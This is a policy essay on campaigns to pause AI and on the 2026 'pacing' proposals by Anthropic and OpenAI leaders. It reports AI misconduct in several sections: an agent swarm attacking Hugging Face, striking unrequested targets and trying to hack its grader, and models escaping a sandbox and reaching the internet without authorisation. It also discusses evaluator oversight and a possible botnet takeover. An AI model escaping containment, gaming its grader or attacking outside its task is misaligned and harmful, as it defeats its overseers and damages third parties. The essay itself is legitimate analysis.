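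### The protest and the lawmakers' letter

PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) said that the group's ultimate goal was a moratorium, but that for now it wanted "basic accountability". It asked Google DeepMind to:

- count any publicly accessible model as deployed;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
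- say which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model, and when.

Some protesters went beyond this modest message. According to Loubser's article in the local newspaper, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, they staged a mock trial, and a man who had flown in from Philadelphia said that AI was going to "kill you and your kids". The article presented the event as a call for a pause, so anyone at Google who relied on it could easily have missed the request for timely reports.

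On 29 August PauseAI repeated the three requests in an open letter to Demis Hassabis. About 60 British politicians had signed it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI volunteers had recruited signatories by emailing their own representatives. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) mentions the risk of human extinction but doesn't ask Google to stop or slow its work.

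### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind denied the charge in the press. A spokesperson said the company's development process included "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The company named three other outside testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March. This partly met the third request, though only for one model. The timing also made the first statement look misleading, because most readers would assume checks in a "development process" happen before release.

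The letter probably helped bring out these details. The request was specific, Google's answer matched part of it, and Google hadn't answered the same question in April. But TIME also pressed the company, and Google may have had more to say by August. If the institute hadn't yet received the model in early April, answering then would have been embarrassing.

PauseAI has a much weaker claim to credit for the model card. By 2 April, Google had already promised a report, and it published both the card and the 17-page document about two months before the protest. Pressure from the press may have led Google to publish sooner, though Doshi's explanation suggests that the company had always planned to publish a card eventually.

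A week after the letter, Michaël Trazzi began his hunger strike outside the same offices, asking Hassabis for a conditional halt, and got no immediate response. Google may have objected more to the demand for a halt than to the people making it, but Trazzi also lacked the support of 60 politicians. PauseAI had asked for the testers' names on its own in June, and Google gave them only after the politicians joined in. A group known for wanting a halt can therefore get an answer to a small request, but it may need respectable allies.

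### Later Gemini releases

Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model to that month and says it contains more information than earlier cards. According to a note on an online copy, the company briefly posted the card on 18 November, a few hours before the expected release. This source is weak, but the card probably did come out on the day of the release. That month the company also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks.

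This was an improvement on March, but it doesn't show that Google had accepted PauseAI's definition of deployment. According to PauseAI's timeline, the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on the day Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview". Google also called Gemini 3 Pro a preview, so it could have followed the same rule both times, publishing a card when a model reaches preview. Another "experimental" model that anyone can use would test whether Google has accepted PauseAI's definition.

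Google may have been preparing for California's SB 53, which would take effect in January, trying to avoid another round of bad press, or both.

Google seems to have gone back to leaving its outside testers unnamed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter published a complaint that the Gemini 3 documents still didn't name the institutions involved.

Later models have had less detailed reporting. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable, which is reasonable. But in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), Google described the new model as its most advanced for complex tasks. Google DeepMind's safety page, which lists a framework update from April 2026, names only Gemini 3 Pro under its full safety reports. Readers who want the newer model's test results apparently have only the card's summary.

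### How FLI grades the companies

FLI has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. A forum post about the first edition quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". In that edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades AI companies on safety. FLI's staff collect public evidence on each company, such as model cards, policies, test results and news reports. They also email the companies 35 questions about matters that companies rarely publish. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and most of the rest concern outside testing, the internal use of models, and safety teams. Seven outside experts grade the companies in the areas they know best and decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. FLI averages the experts'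 grades within each of six areas, then averages the six results. It can't independently verify what the companies report.

The index is partly tied to FLI's campaign for a halt. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered FLI's survey, so replying can improve its score.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey | Chief executive signed the superintelligence statement |
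|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | No |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | D | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No | No |

Participation grew until the end of 2025. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five of the eight companies FLI graded for that edition had taken part in the survey for the first time. In 2026, five of nine took part. According to FLI, xAI had answered in earlier editions but not in the 2026 one.

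FLI made both requests in the last two columns, so the responses are useful to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered its survey. None of their leaders endorsed its proposed ban, though a few current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. OpenAI answered the survey even though it had subpoenaed FLI the previous October, and one of its answers reflected badly on it. When asked about reporting to governments, it said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

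Answering a questionnaire is a much smaller concession for a company than endorsing a ban, so the companies might have responded the same way no matter who asked.

### Whether the grades changed anything

Of the eight companies graded in both recent editions, four did worse in 2026 and only Meta improved. The comparison is rough, because FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. But it gives little reason to think that poor grades led the companies to improve.

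Meta rose partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs, and FLI notes that they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. The deadlines explain this better than the grades do, since companies have more reason to avoid a fine than a D grade.

Many of FLI's questions concern whistleblowing, so companies' whistleblowing policies are a natural place to look for its influence. Anthropic expanded its reporting channel for staff in March 2026, three months after the December edition. But Anthropic isn't known to have credited FLI, and SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, which had just taken effect, could also explain the change. Z.ai answered the survey, yet in July FLI was still urging it to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. FLI also said Meta had a reasonable policy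 on paper but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. It recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse these changes.

Comparing FLI with SaferAI, which also grades the companies but doesn't campaign for a halt, may not show whether FLI's reputation makes companies less responsive, because the two groups' assessments overlap. FLI bases its assessment of safety frameworks on SaferAI's indicators and uses evidence that SaferAI collected. FLI's own experts do only the grading. A company that fixes a weakness in its framework could therefore be responding to either group, or to both. A better test would be for each group to separately send the companies the same new question and see whether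 one gets more answers.

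## Company leaders call for a slower pace in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. By the end of November OpenAI had twice paused the training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic had postponed the training of its next one. People who wanted a halt had been asking for something like this since 2023, but Amodei said that pacing, the term the industry had adopted, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

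### The attack on Hugging Face and the staff letter

The Hugging Face break-in in July involved a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Amodei, citing METR's investigation of 26 August, describes agents attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this timeframe in the essay's opening argument.

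On 28 July, a month before METR's investigation came out, employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. The total number of signatures soon passed 1,200.

The signatories, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development.

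The letter was a request to prepare for a slowdown, and people could sign it without wanting one yet. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter, thought this was one reason so many people signed. The drafters also avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and didn't describe the full extent of the danger, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether to halt development or how dangerous it was. The 1,200 signatures are therefore good evidence that many employees wanted a way to slow development, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to slow it that summer.

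Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies had also learned that the government could slow them without their consent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Companies that have faced such restrictions have a selfish reason to prefer agreed rules, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe.

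Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, then resigned and posted about it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon's post and resignation with making concern about AI safety mainstream shortly before Amodei wrote.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

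His plan had three steps, which he said the world need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
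- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step supports the other two, because no company will slow down for long based on a rival's unverified promise. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted the companies to start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time, and to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during the slowdown.

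He disagreed with the earlier halt advocates. Linking to the Future of Life Institute's letter, he wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models were a "gold mine" for this research, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

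That argument is reasonable for laboratory research, and Holden Karnofsky had made a similar one in February, but it is less convincing for institutions. FLI's letter had also asked for oversight and for the tracking of large pools of computing power, neither of which required a more capable model to experiment on. More than three years later, over a thousand employees asked the government to help develop tools for pacing because the world still lacked them. A short pause in 2023 might not have produced these tools, but the weak models of the time were no reason to delay work on them.

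Altman agreed, saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Hassabis also expressed support, as Alberto reports. In Davos that January, he had said he would favour a pause if everyone else agreed.

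The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation mattered most, reacted badly. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The White House later accepted smaller parts of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting incidents and said that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

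### The proposals of 30 November

In this second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A company would also face a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness even if they had complied with the law.

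OpenAI also published an essay that day. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and said society could relax the limits as safety techniques improved. Companies would need to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI thought the most promising way to set these thresholds was to combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

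The table compares the main proposals of 2026 with what critics had already asked for.

| Proposal | Closest earlier demand | Would development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (staff letter) | Monitoring for a treaty, as PauseAI and MIRI want | No, but governments could use the tools for a halt |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Stein-Perlman's request for outside auditors | No |
| Limits on the rate of progress (Amodei) | FLI's 2023 letter, in a much weaker form | No, it would slow down |
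| Agreements with authoritarian governments (Amodei) | MIRI's treaty, without the ban | No |
| Power to block training or release (Amodei) | Conditional commitments to pause, with a regulator in charge | Only for models that fail the standards |
| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI) | FLI's 2025 statement | At a threshold, until the safeguards are good enough |

Most of these are reforms that the companies were now demanding of themselves and one another. OpenAI's proposal comes closest to a demand for a halt. Unlike the ban in FLI's 2025 statement, it would let companies continue until the next threshold, so the burden would fall later. But OpenAI's leaders accepted that some systems should not exist until certain conditions are met. Altman wrote that "society will have to decide how much smarter than people" AI should become, in a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of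 future’*. In 2023 he had complained that FLI's letter lacked nuance about where to pause. Perplexity could be one way to set that point, though OpenAI gave no figure in the reported proposals.

OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to the same. On its own, this commitment would be hard to enforce, because a company could dispute until very late that it had given up humanity's control. Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, named capabilities and safeguards, so critics could compare the two.

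### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei called for a slower pace. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was also slowing new model releases because of concerns about security and alignment.

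In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". That is plausible, since its closest rival had not paused in a comparable way at the time, but the only account of how much OpenAI lost is its own.

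In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had continued to release advanced models despite their public calls to slow down. By the end of that month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and held back full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

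Anthropic had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

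The delay is less than a quarter of the six months that FLI had asked of every lab, and it applies to one stage of one model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller experiments were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it also began requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. The company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January.

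This was close to what Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause had required. The company judged that its safeguards were not good enough for its next model and postponed the training. But the delay was voluntary and based on a standard it had not published, so outsiders have no text they can cite to argue that six weeks was too short. The delay also weakens the company's argument against stopping alone. Anthropic stopped briefly without waiting for OpenAI, so it evidently believes that delaying alone can be worth the drawbacks. Its disagreement with Guido Reichstadter and other critics who wanted it to stop at once is now partly about how long a company can reasonably wait.

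Anthropic's other voluntary measure was a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. This gives researchers a little time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help develop its successor. The wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He called Anthropic's waiting period an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

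### The evaluators start work

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessors had. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

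Anthropic and OpenAI had both first sought much more control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

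Zac Hatfield-Dodds listed largely the same problems in 2024, when he explained why Zach Stein-Perlman's request for outside auditors was hard to grant. Two years later, Anthropic worked out an answer to each within about a month of Amodei's promise. Auditing had matured by then, and Anthropic may have had nobody as suitable to invite in 2024. But the speed suggests that the company's priorities had also been part of the difficulty.

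In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In April Anthropic had defined its highest threshold for automated research as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and it has said that it cannot guarantee on its own that AI beyond that threshold would be safe. METR may have measured something different, but if it measured the same thing, Anthropic had almost reached the threshold, and the public learned this from an outside group.

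The arrangement still has weaknesses. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI will do the same. METR is not short of money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, but it can't do this work without the companies' permission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised both companies for making the commitment but complained that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought the labs had good intentions but also had intellectual property to hide, which had made full access expensive and annoying for them.

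### Incidents, staff and outside critics as causes

The incidents best explain the shift toward a slower pace. OpenAI's pauses in August and September each followed a failure in its own systems, and Amodei named the attack on Hugging Face as one of two things that changed his mind. The link to Anthropic's delay in November is less direct. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had caused it. But in September he had told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and Anthropic may have been following that advice.

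The employees probably influenced how the leaders responded. Amodei called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to the website of the employees' letter, published six weeks earlier. His second and third steps also resemble the international effort the employees wanted. But the letter and the essay could both have come from discussions already under way inside the companies, and Altman's remark the day after the letter suggests that some leaders needed little persuading. The influence of Coxon's resignation is harder to assess, because nothing connects it to the essay except that it raised public concern shortly beforehand.

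Among the outside critics, METR has the strongest claim to have influenced Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. On 28 July, the same day as the staff letter, it published a post on how independent researchers could investigate AI systems after misalignment incidents and what access they might need. The proposal closely matched the post, and Amodei named METR as an example. METR then became the first group to receive that level of access. Unlike most critics, it also had a working relationship with the company and enough staff to carry out the evaluations.

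The halt advocates can't show anything similar. Amodei dismissed their 2023 proposal, and in November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Years of petitions may have made a slowdown easier to imagine, and "pacing" may have sounded moderate because others had been demanding a ban. The research on radical flanks only weakly supports this, since radical aims alone did not raise support for moderates. The companies also changed course just after AI systems had done some of what the halt advocates had warned about, which would have been alarming even without the petitions.

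### Who would gain from a slower race

Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share sale before Amodei's first essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Some readers took the September essay as marketing, since warning that a product is too powerful to rush also promotes it as powerful.

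The stock market's reaction to the second essay gives this some support. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Anthropic's own shares were up about 8% in early trading, so announcing a delay did not obviously hurt the company with investors. But Anthropic had already sold its shares by then, and postponing its next model for publicity would have been expensive.

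The more serious charge is that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Amodei came close to admitting this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". O'Callahan (2026), who signed the staff letter, answered the charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the letter, that all the signatories he knew were sincere, and that people might prefer to look for hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing.

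He is probably right that his colleagues are sincere, but sincere people can support a rule that benefits their employer. Whether pacing benefits the leading companies depends on its design. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier, or a threshold that nobody may cross without better safeguards, would bind the leaders first and let the others catch up. The pause proposed in FLI's 2023 letter would have done the same to OpenAI. Audits and embedded evaluators favor the leaders, since rich companies can afford them more easily. Chip controls hold Chinese companies back under any of these designs, which helps explain the reaction in the Global Times.

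### "You need to stop the car"

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop AI development, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

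He argued that the 14-day waits would gain little time. Suppose that AI has begun to improve itself and that Anthropic will lose control of Claude after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. He thought six generations might be a gross overestimate, in which case the delay would be even shorter.

By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that he had said could greatly reduce the risk. The calculation leaves out the postponed pretraining and anything researchers might learn during each wait. On these assumptions, most of the delay depends on the law, because what Anthropic promised to do alone would provide a sixth to a quarter of it.

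Häggström's deeper objection was that Anthropic would adopt the longer wait only if its competitors had to do the same. He thought that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. By late November the safety community was debating whether to stop unilaterally, a proposal known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander had written an essay against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the essay.

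Amodei answered that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that he believed companies could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believed companies could build it safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. He also pointed out that only the first of these reasons depends on other countries continuing to develop AI. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it, and presumed the answer was no.
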